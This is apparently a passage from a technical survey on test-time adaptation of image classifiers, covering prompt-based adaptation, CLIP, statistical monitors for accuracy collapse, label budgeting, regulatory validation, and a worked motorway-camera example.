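The first sum is the entropy of the predictions over the batch. The second, weighted by λ, compares the batch's class-token statistics at each layer i with the recorded source values, marked s. It penalises prompts that push the features away from those seen in training, which guards against predicting one class for every image. FOA also shifts each image's final features directly towards the source average.

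The next table compares FOA with Tent on a ViT-Base, using ImageNet-C at severity 5 and batches of 64.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| Tent, 32-bit weights | 59.6 | 5,165 |
| FOA, 32-bit weights | 66.3 | 832 |
| FOA, 8-bit weights | 63.5 | 208 (estimated) |

Removing the gradients cut memory use to about a sixth. The further drop to 208 MB is an idealized estimate that Niu and colleagues calculated by dividing the 32-bit value by four.

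FOA saves memory but not time. It runs the network K times on every batch, so if images kept arriving while it computed, it would also miss some unless the device had computing power to spare. It also relies on statistics from the current batch, so a batch containing only cars would probably make its predictions worse, as happens with batch normalisation. Still, FOA's 6.7-point lead over Tent shows that adding a prompt to a frozen network can work better than updating the normalisation weights.

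### Large pretrained models

A model trained on very varied data has already seen many of the conditions that would count as a shift for an ImageNet classifier. According to Dong, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels*, CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions. It computes a feature vector f for the image and a vector t_c for a phrase describing each class c, and predicts

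p(y | x) = exp(cos(f, t_y)/τ) / Σ_c exp(cos(f, t_c)/τ)

where cos is the cosine similarity and τ is a temperature. Suppose τ is 0.01 and an image has a similarity of 0.25 to "a photo of a wolf" and 0.23 to "a photo of a husky". CLIP then gives the wolf a probability of 88%. If a better description of huskies raises the second similarity to 0.26, the husky gets 73%.

An operator can change CLIP's predictions by rewriting the class descriptions, without any test images or weight updates. Dong and colleagues describe methods that use a language model to write several visual descriptions of each class, and one that replaces the scientific names of species with common English ones. In another study they cite, adding random words to the class names worked about as well as using descriptions from a language model, so some of the benefit may come from averaging over many phrases rather than from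 the information in them. Once the descriptions are fixed, the classifier is a frozen model, and any adaptation method should have to beat it rather than CLIP with its default phrases.

Updating CLIP at test time can still help. Kojima and colleagues found that training on the model's confidence raised accuracy by several points on shifted versions of ImageNet, but by less than one point on specialised datasets.

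Other methods keep CLIP's weights frozen and either learn a prompt in the text encoder from the test images or store a *cache* of earlier image features with their predicted classes and use it to adjust later predictions. As with added modules, the operator can delete the prompt or cache to recover the original model, but wrong predictions can still affect either one. FOA's result favours learning a prompt, but it comes from an ImageNet classifier and a comparison with Tent alone, so it doesn't show whether prompts or caches match weight updates on CLIP.

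### Better training data or new labels

Broader training data and augmentation improve the frozen model before the data change, and they add no computation per prediction. However, the developer has to anticipate the new conditions to some extent, and the augmentations that Hendrycks and colleagues tried helped little on images of French shopfronts.

Retraining on new labelled data doesn't depend on such foresight, and it can also correct a concept shift. The yearbook experiment by Gandelsman and colleagues allows a rough comparison between retraining and adaptation. Test-time training added 0.3 points to the model trained on the oldest photographs, while training on the most recent of the three earlier quarters instead, with no adaptation, added 2.1. The experiment had no error bars and covered only one slow change.

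Labels take time to collect, so retraining suits changes that last for weeks or years, such as new fashions or a replacement scanner. It is too slow to help a car in a fog bank that lasts ten minutes. For such short shifts, the practical alternative to adaptation is a source model already trained on more varied weather, including fog.

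## Monitoring an adapting classifier and deciding when to update it

An operator who lets a classifier adapt has to notice when the updates make it worse. The model's own confidence is the easiest signal to monitor, but entropy minimisation raises it whether or not the predictions are right. Average confidence can even be higher after a model has collapsed onto one class than it was before.

In *AETTA*, Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2024) adapted a ResNet-18 to the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-100-C in turn. They compared its average confidence in each batch, after a standard correction for overconfidence, with its true accuracy. The average gap was 58.3 percentage points for Tent and 76.6 for EATA, both of which failed on this stream.

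Another way to estimate accuracy is to test the adapted model on stored, labelled source images. This estimate was 11.0 points off for Tent and 1.7 for EATA, because a collapsed model also fails on source images. It was 46.1 points off for CoTTA, which had not collapsed, because clean source images are much easier to classify than corrupted ones. Testing on source images can therefore reveal a collapse, but it does not measure accuracy under the shift well.

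### A statistical alarm on the error rate

Schirmer and colleagues do not try to estimate accuracy. Their monitor tests whether the error rate has risen above a limit that the operator sets in advance. It tracks the running average

R̄ₜ = (1/t) Σₖ Rₖ(pₖ)

where pₖ is the model after its k-th update and Rₖ(pₖ) is its error rate on the data arriving at step k. The alarm should sound if R̄ₜ exceeds R₀ + ε, where R₀ is the source model's error rate under normal conditions and ε is the increase that the operator will tolerate.

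If labels were available, the monitor could compute an upper bound U on R₀ from source images and a lower bound Lₜ on R̄ₜ from the stream, and sound the alarm when Lₜ > U + ε. The monitor checks after every batch, so Lₜ must stay valid over thousands of checks. An ordinary 95% confidence interval allows a 5% chance of error at a single check, and repeated checks make it much more likely that random fluctuations will trigger a false alarm. Schirmer and colleagues therefore use a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds that are all valid at once with a stated probability. These bounds are wider at the start and narrow as data accumulate.

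To replace the missing labels, they call a prediction uncertain if one minus its highest class probability exceeds a threshold λ. The error rate at one step is then

P(wrong) = P(uncertain) − P(uncertain but right) + P(certain but wrong)

The monitor can count the uncertain predictions, but the other two terms require labels. It therefore drops the last term and replaces the middle one with its value on labelled source images:

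error rate ≥ P(uncertain on the stream) − P(uncertain but right on source images)

Suppose the model is uncertain about 40% of the stream, and 6% of source images are uncertain but right. The bound puts the error at 34% or more. This holds only if, averaged over the stream so far,

P(uncertain but right) ≤ P(uncertain but right on source images) + P(certain but wrong)

If 15% of the stream is uncertain but right and 5% is certain but wrong, the condition fails, because 15 is more than 6 + 5. The true error is then 40 − 15 + 5 = 30%, so the 34% bound is too high.

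The condition thus fails when a model becomes needlessly uncertain, which can cause false alarms. Overconfidence does not violate the condition, but it lowers the bound and can cause a missed alarm. To limit this, the monitor resets the threshold λ after each update. It runs the adapted model on the labelled source images and finds the λ that best separates right predictions from wrong ones. If Tent has made every prediction more confident, the threshold moves too. This probably also explains how the monitor can detect a collapse. A collapsed model gets nearly all the source images wrong, so the best threshold counts almost every prediction as uncertain.

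If the condition holds and the images are independent, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α_source + α_test, the sum of the error probabilities allowed for the two bounds. Schirmer and colleagues set these to 2.5% and 17.5%, for a total of 20%.

### What the monitor detected

They tested it with Tent, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT, usually with a tolerance of five points:

- On ordinary ImageNet images, the alarm correctly stayed silent for all four methods.
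- On ImageNet-C with Gaussian noise at severity 5, it sounded within 25 batches of 32 images for every method.
- On yearbook portraits, with a model trained on pictures from 1930 to 1969 and tested on later ones, it also sounded correctly.
- On satellite images from the years after training, the error rose but stayed under the limit, and the alarm stayed silent.

In another test, the noise grew gradually. Adapting with Tent delayed the point at which the error crossed the limit, and the label-free bound stayed close to the one computed with labels. A simpler monitor, which treated the model's uncertainty as its error, missed the crossing in three of four cases. It also raised a false alarm for CoTTA on ordinary images.

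In a test for collapse, Tent adapted a model to images with mild noise at a learning rate of 0.1, which was far too high. After a few steps the model assigned every image to one class. The alarm went off shortly afterwards, even with the tolerance raised to 20 points.

The monitor needs labelled source images, and the main experiments used 1,000. Schirmer and colleagues report that using 100 made little difference beyond a slight delay on the gradual shift. That is hard to reconcile with their formula. They add a margin of √(log(1/α_source)/n) to the measured source error, which is about 6 points for n = 1,000 images and 19 for n = 100. An operator should calculate this margin before relying on only 100 images. Even with 1,000 images and a tolerance of five points, the error has to rise by more than 11 points before the alarm can sound.

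Running 1,000 source images through the network after every batch of 32 also takes about 31 times as many predictions as the batch itself. Schirmer and colleagues suggest doing this less often.

### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee covers only false alarms, so the monitor can still miss failures. With two methods that adapt only the last layer, the bound was too loose to trigger an alarm under severe noise. Using each image's distance from the nearest class prototype, instead of the classifier's uncertainty, gave a tighter bound. The monitor also depends on a condition that nobody can check without labels from the stream. The condition held in nearly all the tests, but failed throughout for the frozen model at severity 5, where the threshold never changes.

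Consecutive frames from a camera are not independent, so the proof of the 20% limit on false alarms does not cover video. The running average also responds slowly to changes late in a long stream. If a model's error is 10% for 10,000 batches and then jumps to 90%, the average takes about 2,300 more batches to pass 25%. Restarting the monitor every day would avoid this delay, but the 20% limit would then apply to each day separately, which could mean one false alarm every five days on average.

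An alarm also doesn't identify the cause of the error. The monitor compares the adapted model's current error with the source model's error in normal conditions, not with the error the frozen model would have now. Under heavy noise, both models may exceed the limit even though the adapted one is still far better, and switching adaptation off would then increase the error.

### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

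Lee and colleagues' method, AETTA, estimates accuracy without labels or source data. It classifies each batch of images once normally and ten times with dropout. The disagreement D is the share of dropout predictions that differ from the normal ones. If the model's confidence is well calibrated and the dropout versions behave like independently trained models, D equals the expected error.

A collapsed model breaks the first condition, because all its versions agree on the same wrong class. Lee and colleagues therefore multiply the disagreement by a factor that grows when the predictions concentrate on a few classes:

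estimated error = D × (H_avg / H_max)⁻³

H_avg is the entropy of the average prediction over the batch, and H_max is the entropy of an even spread over all classes. If the average prediction is evenly spread, the factor is one. If it has half the maximum entropy, the factor is eight, and a disagreement of 5% becomes an estimated error of 40%.

The table gives the difference between estimated and true accuracy in percentage points, averaged over six adaptation methods and the usual sequence of 15 corruptions.

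| Estimate based on | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 15.3 | 40.7 | 19.7 |
| Accuracy on source images | 14.0 | 22.3 | 26.2 |
| AETTA | 6.0 | 5.7 | 9.2 |

AETTA's estimates were the most accurate on all three datasets, but they were still six to nine points off, which is too much to tell whether adaptation has raised or lowered accuracy by two points. AETTA's correction also assumes that a healthy batch contains a mix of classes. Suppose a motorway camera sees 90% cars at rush hour, the other nine classes share the rest, and the model classifies almost everything correctly. The correction factor is then about 75, so a disagreement of only 1% gives an estimated error of 75%, and the method would probably report a collapse even though the model is working well.

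Lee and colleagues used the estimates to decide when to restore the source weights. Their system resets the model if the last five estimates are lower than the five before them, or if estimated accuracy falls below 20%. This raised accuracy by 11.7 points on average, compared with 8.7 for resetting at every change of corruption, which requires knowing when the changes occur. The resets added 36.8 points for Tent and 48.6 for EATA, but lowered accuracy by between five and six points each for SAR, RoTTA and SoTTA. A reset rule is therefore a good safeguard only for methods that tend to collapse.

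### Updating only when the data have shifted

A monitor can also control the updates. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) describes a method called POEM that treats shift detection as a betting game. Before deployment, the system records the entropy of the source model's predictions on held-out source images. For each test image, it then finds the share u of these source entropies that are no higher than the test image's entropy. Without a shift, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

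The system bets against this even spread. Each image multiplies its capital by

1 + ε(u − 0.5)

where ε is the size and direction of the bet, which the system adjusts as it goes. Without a shift the average factor is one, so the game is fair and the capital should not grow much. In a fair game, the chance that it ever reaches 20 times the starting sum is at most 5%. If fog makes predictions less certain and u is around 0.9, a bet of ε = 1 multiplies the capital by 1.4 per image, and nine images are enough to pass 20.

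The same bet sets the target for the update. The system changes the normalisation layers to move the image's entropy from position u among the source entropies to position

ũ = ½εu² + u(1 − ε/2)

With ε = 1, an image at 0.9 gets a target of 0.855, which is slightly more confident. With ε = 0, the target equals the current position, so there is essentially nothing to correct. The updates therefore shrink towards zero when the system finds no evidence of a shift. If the model has become too confident, ε turns negative and the update makes it less confident, whereas Tent would make it even more confident.

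However, matching the source entropies does not ensure correct predictions. As Schirmer and colleagues point out, entropy can change with or without a loss of accuracy. A run of difficult but ordinary images could also lead the betting test to signal a shift, and a model could recover its normal confidence while still confusing lorries with cars.

### Buying a few labels

Some operators can pay a person to label a few images while the classifier is in use. *WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026) studies how to allocate these labels over a stream of unknown length. Earlier methods requested one to three labels for every batch, whereas WISE-ATTA requests one label for some batches and none for the rest.

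The system requests a label when a batch has unusually many confident predictions compared with the last 250 batches. Huzaifa and colleagues argue that a correction works best while the model is fairly stable. Within the batch, the system picks the image whose prediction differs most from that of a moving-average copy of the model, since adaptation is still changing how the model classifies that image. The label is then used to update the final classification layer as well as the normalisation layers. If the system is using its label budget too slowly, it becomes less selective.

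These are the average error rates for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at severity 5, in one continuous stream with batches of 64:

| Method | Labels per batch | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 0 | 70.9 |
| EATA without its penalty | 0 | 56.9 |
| EATTA | 1 | 54.6 |
| HILTTA | 3 | 53.7 |
| WISE-ATTA | 0.5 | 54.2 |
| WISE-ATTA | 1 | 53.3 |

At half a label per batch, the stream of 750,000 images uses about 5,900 labels. This reduced the error by 2.7 points compared with the best method without labels. Choosing carefully when to use the labels accounted for 0.7 of those points, since spreading the same number evenly gave an error of 54.9%.

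Small labelling budgets appear to help more on shorter streams. Labelling one image in every fifth batch, about 94 labels in all, reduced a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 58.0% to 53.9%. On hand-drawn sketches of ImageNet objects, about 156 labels reduced a vision transformer's error from 66.8% to 59.1%. EATA's filtered updates did almost as well without labels, with errors of 54.0% and 59.4% on the same two tests, so an operator should try better filtering before collecting labels. Labels clearly helped the transformer on ImageNet-R, where its error was 44.7% at the same budget, compared with 48.8% for EATA.

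Huzaifa and colleagues also tried updating the model only on the one in five batches that had a label. The error, averaged over the two datasets and two networks, rose by only 0.1 percentage points, to 55.8%, so most of the updates on unlabelled batches were unnecessary in this test.

Late labels can greatly increase error. When labels arrived 50 batches after the request, the transformer's error on the sketches rose from 58.0% to 67.9%, and with a 200-batch delay it reached 93.0%. The ResNet-50's error rose much less, from 64.6% to 66.2%. At ten images per second, 50 batches pass in just over five minutes, faster than most people could return a label. A clinic that takes 200 scans a day would have 16 days to return one.

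### What an update does to earlier validation

Developers test the source model on chosen data, record its error rates and approve it. This validation applies only to the weights they tested, and the first update replaces those with weights that nobody has tested. Two hospitals that install the same classifier will also have different classifiers after a week, because each copy has learned from its own hospital's patients.

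A developer can instead validate the procedure by running the complete system, with its update rule, limits and resets, on many recorded streams in their natural order, and reporting the worst results as well as the average. After deployment, the operator can retest the adapted weights on the original validation images at fixed intervals and record which weights produced each prediction. The retest would show forgetting and most collapses, but not whether the model handles the new conditions correctly.

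Regulators have begun to address models that change after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration can authorise a *predetermined change control plan*, which lets the maker of a medical device later make specified changes without a new application. Under its guidance on AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. A classifier that updates itself on every batch is hard to fit into such a plan, because no one can test the new weights before they are used. The plan would have to rely on tested limits on how far the weights can move.

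In the European Union, the AI Act (2024) deals more directly with learning after sale. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 15 will require developers of such systems to reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address any such feedback loops. Pseudo-labels create a similar loop, although the outputs alter the weights rather than the inputs. The article also calls for measures against data poisoning, and adapting models are exposed to this through their test inputs. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the developer determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

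### A worked decision for a motorway camera

Suppose a road authority has a camera that photographs 3,600 vehicles an hour and a vision transformer that sorts them into ten classes. The source model misclassifies 12% of vehicles in clear weather, and the authority worries about fog. The authority has 1,000 labelled source images and one person who can label 100 images a day.

The first consideration is how quickly the classifier adapts. In experiments by Press and colleagues, accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, which this camera takes three and a half hours to collect. Adaptation may therefore help in fog that lasts all day, but the authority should rely on a frozen model trained on foggy pictures for fog that clears within an hour.

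For long fogs, the authority can run two copies of the classifier. The frozen copy supplies the official counts, while the adapted copy classifies the same pictures but its output is not used. The difference in accuracy between the copies depends only on pictures they classify differently, so the person should label a random sample of only those. Suppose the copies disagree on 8% of the pictures from a foggy day. Among 100 labelled disagreements, the adapted copy is right in 60, the frozen copy in 25 and neither in 15. The adapted copy is then more accurate by (0.60 − 0.25) × 8% = 2.8 points, with a standard error of about 0.7, which is enough to justify using it in the next long fog. If the adapted copy were right in 45 and the frozen copy in 40, the difference would be 0.4 points with about the same standard error, and the authority should keep the frozen copy. The labels can arrive a day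 late because they are used to measure accuracy, not to train the model.

When the adapted copy supplies the counts, the authority can protect them as follows:

1. *Limit the updates.* Restore the source weights when the fog clears, and in any case after 1,000 updates, which takes about 18 hours at 64 pictures per batch. Skip uncertain pictures, as EATA does.
2. *Compare the class counts.* If the adapted copy suddenly assigns far more vehicles to one class and the frozen copy does not, suspect a collapse. If both counts rise, the traffic has probably changed. AETTA's correction can't make this distinction because it uses only one model.
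3. *Set an alarm on the error rate.* With a source error of 12%, a margin of 6 points for the 1,000 source images and a tolerance of 5, Schirmer and colleagues' monitor would sound when its lower bound on the error passes 23%. Successive vehicles are not independent, so the authority should first measure the rate of false alarms on recorded traffic.
4. *Fall back in two stages.* If the class counts diverge or the alarm sounds, return to the frozen copy at once and reset the adapted one. Then label a random sample of all the current pictures, including those on which the copies agree. If the frozen copy's error is also too high, mark the counts as unreliable until the fog clears, and add the labelled pictures to the next training set.
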